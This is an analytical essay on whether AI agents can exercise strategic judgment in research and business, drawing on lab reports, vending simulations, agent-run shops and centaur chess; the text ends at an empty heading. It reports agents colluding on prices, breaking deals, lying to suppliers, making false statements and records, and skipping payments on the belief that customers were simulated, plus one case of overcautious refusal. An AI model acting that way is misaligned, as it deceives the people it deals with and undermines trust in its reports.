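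By late 2026 AI agents were doing much of the work at AI companies, but people still set the priorities. In most tests, AI was worse than experts at judging research. But a model trained on the results of thousands of earlier comparisons predicted new results better than experts did.

### Tests that experts mark

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of what an AI can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's retelling of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Another summary uses the phrase "borderline-useful", so it is unclear how far short of being useful the best designs fell. In a second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

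METR's researchers are good judges of whether an evaluation would help them, since they would use it. But they were scoring proposals, and a design that looks unpromising can turn out to expose an important weakness. The philosophy task has a deeper problem, because no experiment can settle whether a philosophical argument is good. The test therefore has to use some people's opinions as its standard, and a model loses marks for disagreeing with them even when it is right.

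METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

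In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of staff. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

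They also preferred their own output to better human work. This would be a serious problem in a fully automated firm, where AI both proposes the plans and chooses among them. In a human-led firm, someone might notice that a person's plan was better.

### Predicting which ideas will work

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs on which researchers reported strong confidence. Human researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so the model may have been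 only slightly better than guessing.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would succeed. Baig and colleagues also kept only the pairs that experts felt sure about, which left out the close decisions, where better judgment might be most valuable.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions with actual results. The study gave models pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked them which had performed better. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance. But a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs with known results, and given a tool for finding related papers, was right 77% of the time on 1,585 newer pairs. On pairs of language-processing ideas that 25 experts also judged, it was right 64.4%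 of the time and the experts 48.9%.

On this narrow question, the trained model had an absolute advantage over people, who did no better than chance. It had learned from far more results than any researcher sees in a career. The method may not extend to corporate strategy, because nobody could assemble 6,000 comparable pairs of mergers. The choice was also simpler than the one a research director faces, because both ideas in a pair had the same goal. The system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

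Models have also beaten experts in neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed models and experts two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered ones. The models picked the real version about 81% of the time and the experts 63%.

Proposing ideas is a different skill from predicting their results. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea written by either an expert or an AI. Reviewers who had seen only the proposals had rated the AI's ideas higher. When reviewers saw the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the experts' ideas, and on many measures the experts' ideas scored higher. The AI's ideas came from a 2024 model, so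 the result is weak evidence about the quality of today's models' ideas. It does show that a proposal can impress experts and still disappoint in practice, which is a reason to be cautious about any test in which experts mark only the proposals.

### What OpenAI delegates to its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also sorted the text and code its coding agents produced into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

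That share is a poor measure of AI's influence on research. An agent may need thousands of lines to write a program but only one sentence to recommend dropping a project. If researchers followed such recommendations, AI could steer much of the research even if planning remained a tiny part of its output.

In November a second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examined how often agents finish the work researchers give them. By OpenAI's own estimates, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

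Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

This variation makes the trend hard to interpret, because the average depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents complete 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of difficult coding tasks, and never improve at either. If monitoring makes up 5% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate is 23%. If monitoring's share grows to 43%, the rate rises to 46%. The whole reported improvement could in principle come from researchers learning what to delegate.

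Researchers who come to trust their agents may also give them harder problems, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. The September report contains evidence of shifts in both directions. Agents were doing much more monitoring, but researchers were also delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Without success rates for each kind of work in both months, we can't tell which effect was larger.

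The September data had other complications. An AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The excluded cases were probably often the hardest tasks to check, which are the most relevant here. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of a changing mix of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This is a much cleaner comparison between the models, but the experimenters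 had chosen the goal and the measure of success, so it provides little evidence about whether Fable 5 would help someone decide what to work on.

In interviews described by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers had mixed views of their agents' judgment. They criticised it and complained of "AI slop", or careless machine-made work. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last. These are impressions from a company with an interest in its agents' success, but they suggest that AI was beginning to help choose ideas as well as test them.

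### Why benchmarks promise more

How well agents do real work matters to a firm deciding how much to hand over to them. Naam found that benchmark horizons were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google, comparing the same models at an 80% success rate. For the best model available on 1 September, benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' own horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

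Naam also compared the company data with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that projected very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. The scenario's implied horizons were more than 110 times as long as either company's. He attributes much of the gap to the clear-cut tasks in benchmarks.

If the success rates that OpenAI published follow the same kind of curve that METR fits to its benchmark results, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. METR's estimate for the best models in November was about 40 hours, or 18 times the October figure. The 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's finding that it has grown slowly. The 80% figures extrapolate the curve from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor.

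Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he used to estimate METR horizons, might not be the ideal measure. The rough check doesn't use that index and still shows a large gap. Another is that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the gap between those companies and the best model available, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold differences for the same models.

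The third objection, which matters more, is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an unworkable idea work. Benchmark designers usually remove such tasks. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. An 80% horizon of a few minutes may therefore partly reflect what people ask for.

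Some of the gap may also arise because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, the same task will be longer by METR's measure.

Even if Naam is right, an agent that fails at half of its assignments creates a need for checking, not necessarily for human strategy. A company might keep hundreds of people to inspect its agents' work while an AI decided what the agents should work on. That AI would still have to allow for unreliable agents, which would make its plans harder to carry out.

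### Four measures of who does the research

Other companies have published figures that readers often compare with OpenAI's, but the figures measure different things. Google DeepMind's figure comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), and The Rundown AI explains how Anthropic defines its figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate.

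| Company studied | Who made the estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46% in October |
| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | About 88% |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, partly using Claude's ratings | Research and development work that Claude led, weighted by human working time | 26% in August |
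| Anthropic | METR | Growth in model capabilities since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude if Claude completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of its examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If an engineer then corrected one detail of Claude's work on a task, Anthropic might still count the task as led by Claude, while Google DeepMind might count the code as something a person contributed to.

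Claude's share rose very fast, from below 1% in February. But the share is weighted by working time, so strategic decisions hardly count. If researchers spend 2% of their hours choosing directions, Claude could lead 98% of the work while people made every important choice. The rating also depends partly on Claude's own assessment, so it needs outside checking, especially since Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own work.

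METR's estimate concerns results rather than who did the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They then compared the growth of Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025 with growth over the previous year and a half.

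The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-fold increase ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to confirm it. Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

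People set Anthropic's research priorities throughout this period, so the acceleration is evidence of what a human-led organisation can achieve with AI labour. It doesn't show whether their judgment added anything, because there was no similar AI-run company for comparison. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weak evidence against the idea that human decisions are about to become the main constraint, though METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers.

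### When good judgment is worth most

Judgment about research matters partly because trying ideas is expensive. Suppose one idea in ten works, but one in five works when a researcher with excellent taste picks them. If a company can afford only one experiment, the researcher doubles its chance of success from 10% to 20%. If it can afford 30, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one idea that works without the researcher, and a 99.9% chance with the researcher. AI can therefore replace good judgment by making experiments cheap, even if it lacks good judgment itself.

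Some AI research has become easier in this way. OpenAI reported that each of its active experimenters was running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But even with agents, testing an idea at the scale of a leading model takes a great deal of computing power. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses for it, so choosing one large experiment means giving up another.

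AI could also make human judgment more important for a time, by speeding up everything else. Suppose a project takes 100 days, five of which are spent deciding what to do. If agents do the other 95 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, and the decision takes about a third of that time. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that AI is worst at automating to become the main bottlenecks. A company would then have a strong reason to automate the decision too, even if an AI's decisions were slightly worse, provided that it could correct mistakes easily.

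### Long plans in mathematics

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when ideas are easy to try and a computer can check the results. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

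An internal Claude model needed even less guidance with 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT puzzle lists conditions, each involving up to three of n true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some combination of values meets them all. Trying every combination can take 2^n attempts. Many researchers had believed that the running time of any method must grow exponentially with n. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

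These results are strong evidence that AI can carry out long plans. Many steps in a difficult proof are useless unless later steps also work, so the prover has to put effort into an approach before knowing whether it will succeed. For 3-SAT, the AI also found the central idea. This evidence undermines the argument that people will keep an edge in strategy because AI loses its way in long chains of reasoning. Barak and Edelman don't rely on that argument, since they count a proof as short-term work however long it takes to find.

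Alpöge's account also suggests that his contribution changed during the project. He was useful in choosing the approach, when there was little to check, but fell behind when the remaining work was closer to a finished proof. This is roughly what Barak and Edelman would expect. But we can't tell from one collaboration whether Claude would have found the approach without him, and the 3-SAT result suggests that AI can sometimes find one on its own.

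The lesson for companies is limited because a company usually can't abandon a bad approach and start again the way a mathematician can. A chief executive also usually has to commit the company to one approach, while a mathematical AI can pursue many at once and publish only the one that passes the check. The AI's successes therefore don't show how often its first choice was right.

Mistakes in mathematics can be found quickly, even without a full computer check. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. By contrast, a board that based an acquisition on a similar mistake might not discover it for years.

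People had also chosen both of these problems long before AI solved them. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis mattered because they had spent decades proving results that would follow from it. A computer can confirm that a new theorem is true but not that it was worth proving, which may become clear only as others find uses for it. Repeatedly posing questions that mathematicians later found important would be much better evidence of an AI's strategic judgment than answering their existing questions.

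## Businesses run by AI agents

AI companies let agents do much of their research, but people still choose the direction. A few small businesses have let agents choose it too. Since 2025, AI agents have run simulated vending machines, an office shop, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

By mid-2026, agents could make a profit running a vending business for a simulated year, but an agent-run boutique and an agent-run café were losing money. Many of the agents' mistakes came from poor memory or from customers who tricked them, and newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Agents have made less visible progress at choosing a direction for a business, but it is hard to be sure because few have had to choose one.

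### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in business, built the best-known simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, the company's founders, gave each language model $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it a fee of $2 a day. The model had to find wholesalers on the web, order stock by email and set prices. A second AI agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score was its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

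For comparison, one person with no preparation played for five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, although its worst run ended at $476. Claude's runs lasted about 124 simulated days on average and the person's lasted 67, so the totals overstate Claude's lead. Claude still gained around $14 a day, compared with the person's $5. But a beginner's single attempt is a poor guide to what an experienced operator could do.

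The models' failures usually began when an agent tried to stock the machine on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. A person would have tried again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then, when its account was still being charged the $2 fee, reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action and shortened the supplier's deadline from 30 days to one second.

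Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents failed because of limited memory, although each could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that window had filled, and when they varied the window for a smaller model, the agents with more memory did worse. More likely, an agent misread its situation once and then built on the mistake. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that models make errors more often when their context contains their earlier errors.

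A second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

Petersson's mid-2026 talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.7 in first place, with the best Western models' balances rising by about $800 a month. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, had done worse. Petersson said Anthropic had removed a part of Opus 4.8's training meant to teach business skills. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 trailed Opus 4.7 however much reasoning it did. If skill at business came automatically with general ability, Fable 5 should have won. These results fit Ord's guess that reinforcement learning mostly improves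 models at the kinds of task they practise.

Claude Opus 5 then averaged $11,182 in a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This was a record, but less than a fifth of $63,000. The comparison is rough, because competition lowers profits and the $63,000 is an estimate rather than an actual player's score.

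All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 when the contest began, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Sol persuaded the other two to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5, the winner, went on to break 11 agreements and lie to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

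This was probably not good strategy. Prosecutors can pursue a real company for price-fixing years later, and suppliers remember who lied to them, but the simulation ends after a year. The agents may also know that nobody will suffer. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were part of the simulation. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at winning a game with a known end date.

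### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

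The shop lost money. The agent offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent said it would stop, but it resumed within days. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold for $15 online. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of these failures.

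Anthropic fixed some of these problems in a second phase. It used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave the agent customer records and always showed it what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and by the end of 2025 it rarely had a loss-making week. One of the most effective changes was a rule requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. People wrote that rule after watching the agent make mistakes, so part of the improvement came from human management.

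Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve spending. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that the business became profitable despite this agent. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids it. A fully automated firm that relied on one copy of a model to supervise another would have the same weakness.

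Customers outside Anthropic were harder on the agent. Futurism reported that when the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested a version that started with $1,000, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

By June 2026 Petersson thought that people couldn't run the office vending machine much better than the AI did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports this remark and a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked another of Petersson's agents to buy supplies for a conference. The agent turned down a request that one journalist had backed with a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. Petersson stands to gain from his agents' success, but he admitted that they get overwhelmed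 when many requests arrive at once.

### A boutique and a café

In its next experiment, Andon Labs left a more strategic choice to an agent called Luna, which ran on a series of Claude models. It gave Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease. Luna had to make a profit but could choose what kind of shop to open. It chose a boutique selling books, candles, prints and games, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. It also designed the interior and hired two people. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay.

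KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April 2026 that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely. Between 4 March and 22 June, the shop's balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of rent. It took in $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 on running the AI models, leaving $1,450 towards stock, rent and the wages of two full-time workers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing the local news site SFGate, reported that a visitor in September found no customers and a business losing money fast.

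Luna also managed people badly. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna moved to dismiss them, and Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) explains that the staff handbook had dropped out of the agent's working memory. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The OECD's incident record, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna made false statements about the shop and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

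In Stockholm, an agent called Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority to run a café. In mid-May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was enthusiastic about its first two weeks. But the café's finances had already dropped steeply in April. By early June, Mona, then running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and sold only $9,000 worth of food and drink, a loss of nearly $6,000 before fixed costs. It also told a customer who claimed to have a 99% discount how to get the barista to apply it. According to Willison (2026), Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" after making a mistake with an order. Willison thinks a person should approve messages to outsiders in such experiments.

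Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and the losses stopped growing. Petersson cautioned that this was not a fair comparison, because Gemini had run the café during the unusual crowds that followed newspaper coverage of the opening. GPT-5.5 was harder to fool but sometimes too cautious. It refused to give anything free to someone who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, though the promotion might have been cheap advertising.

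People still made the most important decision at the café, which was to replace the agent in charge, much as a board dismisses a chief executive. In the report's terms, none of these businesses was a fully automated firm.

### Which of these failures were about strategy?

| Kind of failure | Examples from 2025 | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of facts | Trying to stock goods that had not arrived | Forgetting the staff handbook; recording purchases never made |
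| Giving in to customers | Discounts for nearly everyone | Helping with a false 99% discount, but rejecting a forged letter |
| Pricing below cost | Metal cubes sold at a loss | Largely solved in the office shop by the end of 2025 |
| Choosing a direction | Ignoring a profitable request | A boutique with few customers; opening hours never tested |

The failures in the first three rows would ruin a business quickly, but they have little to do with long-range judgment. Better record-keeping could prevent many of them, and some newer models resist tricks that worked in 2025. These failures are therefore weak evidence that humans will keep an edge in strategy.

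The café's opening hours are a better example. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify them, it answered that they were the best hours because it had made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. GPT-5.5 mistook a correlation for an effect, the same confusion that makes conditional forecasts hard to use. The café could easily test earlier hours by opening an hour earlier for two weeks and counting the customers. The agent had the authority to try this but apparently didn't identify a need for it.

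Andon Labs also set up radio stations run by AI, and Petersson complained that they were bad at long-term investment. When one station earned money, for example by selling a $250 advertisement, it spent the money almost immediately, often on new songs. This may be poor planning, or it may be sensible for a young station to spend all its income on attracting listeners. The station in his example had the largest audience of the four, about 60% of listeners. It would take years to find out whether the spending was a good investment, and the chart covers less than six weeks.

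Luna's boutique is the clearest failure of direction, but it is only one shop. The rent might have been too high for any business on that site, and gift shops run by people also fail. A fair test would give human managers the same budget and premises, and repeat the comparison several times.

The strategic mistakes have outlasted some of the simpler ones. This might be because strategy is harder for AI to learn, but the strategic mistakes also became visible later, because an agent that gives away its stock in the first week doesn't get far enough to make mistakes about opening hours. Petersson recalls that the office vending machines barely worked at first and worked reasonably well six months later. Agents have been running shops and cafés for less than a year, so it is too early to say whether they will improve similarly there.

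### Why a simulated year is not a tenth of a decade

In Petersson's comparison, a vending simulation runs for about 2,000 steps, while the other agent tests he lists run for 175 or fewer. But most decisions show their results within days, so the feedback delay is short.

The rules also stay the same. In the original Vending-Bench, each product has a usual price, a usual number of daily sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. The program works out each day's sales from these, with adjustments for the weekday, season, weather and variety of stock, and adds some random noise. Suppose a drink costs $1 wholesale and sells ten a day at $2, and each 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1.5%. Ignoring the adjustments, the daily profit in dollars is

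10·(1 − 1.5x)·(1 + 2x),

where x is the price rise as a fraction. Profit is $10.00 at the usual price, peaks at about $10.20 when the drink costs $2.17, and falls to $9.80 at $2.40. An agent can get close to the best price by trying a few and watching the sales, because whatever it learns in January still holds in December.

In a real market, a supermarket may open across the road or nearby offices may empty. If the chance of an event that changes how the market works is 20% each year, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 89%. A test that covers a single undisturbed year leaves out such events, as well as the decision about which business to be in.

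Newer simulations are more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests of a supermarket, a shop selling across borders, and up to four online stores sharing a warehouse. Andon Labs has also begun copying a real business's records at a chosen moment and simulating what happens next. This would let researchers try many decisions from the same starting point, and the agents are less likely to notice they are being tested. But the customers are still simulated from then on, so their behaviour ten years later would only be the designers' guess.

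A 2024 experiment at the University of Cambridge's business school did include sudden shocks such as Covid-19, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Its 344 human participants, students and managers from a South Asian bank, each ran a car company in a model of the American market. They made decisions for each financial year, aiming to raise the company's market value for as long as possible without being dismissed by a virtual board.

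The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the two best students and two executives. According to The Lowdown Blog (2024), GPT-4o beat them on nearly every measure, including market share and profit, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. One of the researchers told Business Insider that the model was not very good at handling abrupt changes, Entrepreneur reported.

The board also dismissed the executives sooner than the students, which weakens the apparent evidence that people cope better with upheaval. Experience running a real business evidently didn't protect the executives. GPT-4o was also a single player, and an old model by 2026 standards. The result is a reason to include shocks in future tests, but it doesn't show how today's models would respond to them.

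*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes a later experiment in which human boards and a board of AI agents discussed the same business case. Unlike the Cambridge game, a case discussion ends once the board has decided, so judges can assess the quality of the discussion but can't find out whether the company would have prospered.

### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

There is better evidence about what happens when AI advises an owner who keeps control. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes. Half could consult a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle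 East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But Otis and colleagues found that businesses that had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15% from the adviser, while those that had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be only 3.5%, which normal variation in small businesses' results could easily hide.

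The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference came from which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out, so judgment about GPT-4's advice was valuable. A newer model that ranked its own suggestions well, or an agent that carried them out, might help the weaker owners more and leave the stronger owners with less to contribute.

The trial measured what the AI added to the owners' decisions. It had no group of businesses in which GPT-4 decided alone, so it can't show how much the owners' own judgment contributed. It also measured results within months, so an owner who gave up a quick profit to build a base of loyal customers could have counted as a failure.

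## Human and AI teams in chess and other decisions

To measure what a person adds, researchers have to compare the AI alone with the AI and the person together. The Kenyan trial couldn't measure this. Chess has the longest record of such comparisons.

For a decade or more, people working with the best chess engines played better than the engines alone, but people now seem to add almost nothing. In experiments on other kinds of decisions, when the AI was better than the people, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone.

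### Chess players with engines

Garry Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. The next year he began promoting "advanced chess", in which players may consult a computer during the game. Some of the world's best players competed in it at León in Spain until 2002. Both players had computers, so these matches couldn't show whether a person with a computer was better than a computer alone.

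Freestyle chess tournaments were open to any mix of people and machines, including teams of humans and engines, which players call "centaurs". The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's account of a 2005 tournament in which centaurs dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament, finishing ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the engines to look deeply into positions. Even in 2005, knowing how to direct the engines mattered more than knowing a lot about chess.

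The centaurs' lead over computers was smaller than this story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008, and about as many by computers. The teams took 42 of the top 50 places for playing the moves Stockfish 4 rated best, but slightly fewer than half the top places for keeping their errors small. Most of the computer performances with the smallest errors came from one series of matches, which allowed more thinking time than the freestyle events.

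Centaurs were still ahead in 2014, in a tournament whose 30 players could choose each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, lost 13 and drawn 59. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Centaurs had played White, which moves first, more often than engines, but correcting for this only lowers their share of the points from 55.7% to about 54.4%. Some of the lead may also have come from extra computers. Against one engine running on especially powerful hardware, centaurs won four games and lost four.

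Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought centaurs were better at choosing promising plans and could compare engines that disagreed. They also made human mistakes and lost time operating their machines. In one game, a player missed a winning queen move because he trusted several engines that rated it a draw. He thought for three and a half minutes, and in that time his opponent noticed the move while watching another engine. When Nickel tested the position later, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the win, while Houdini took 80 minutes to show the first sign of it. A person could help a great deal here by knowing which engine to trust and which move to analyze for longer.

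Barak and Edelman write in a footnote to their essay that no major advanced chess tournament seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human on each team would be superfluous. The tournaments were already rare by then. Ozymandias (2019), a player writing on a centaur chess forum, counted only three notable sponsored events in the previous decade, the last in 2017. The end of the tournaments is therefore weak evidence by itself that humans had become superfluous, but correspondence chess has continued.

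### Correspondence chess today

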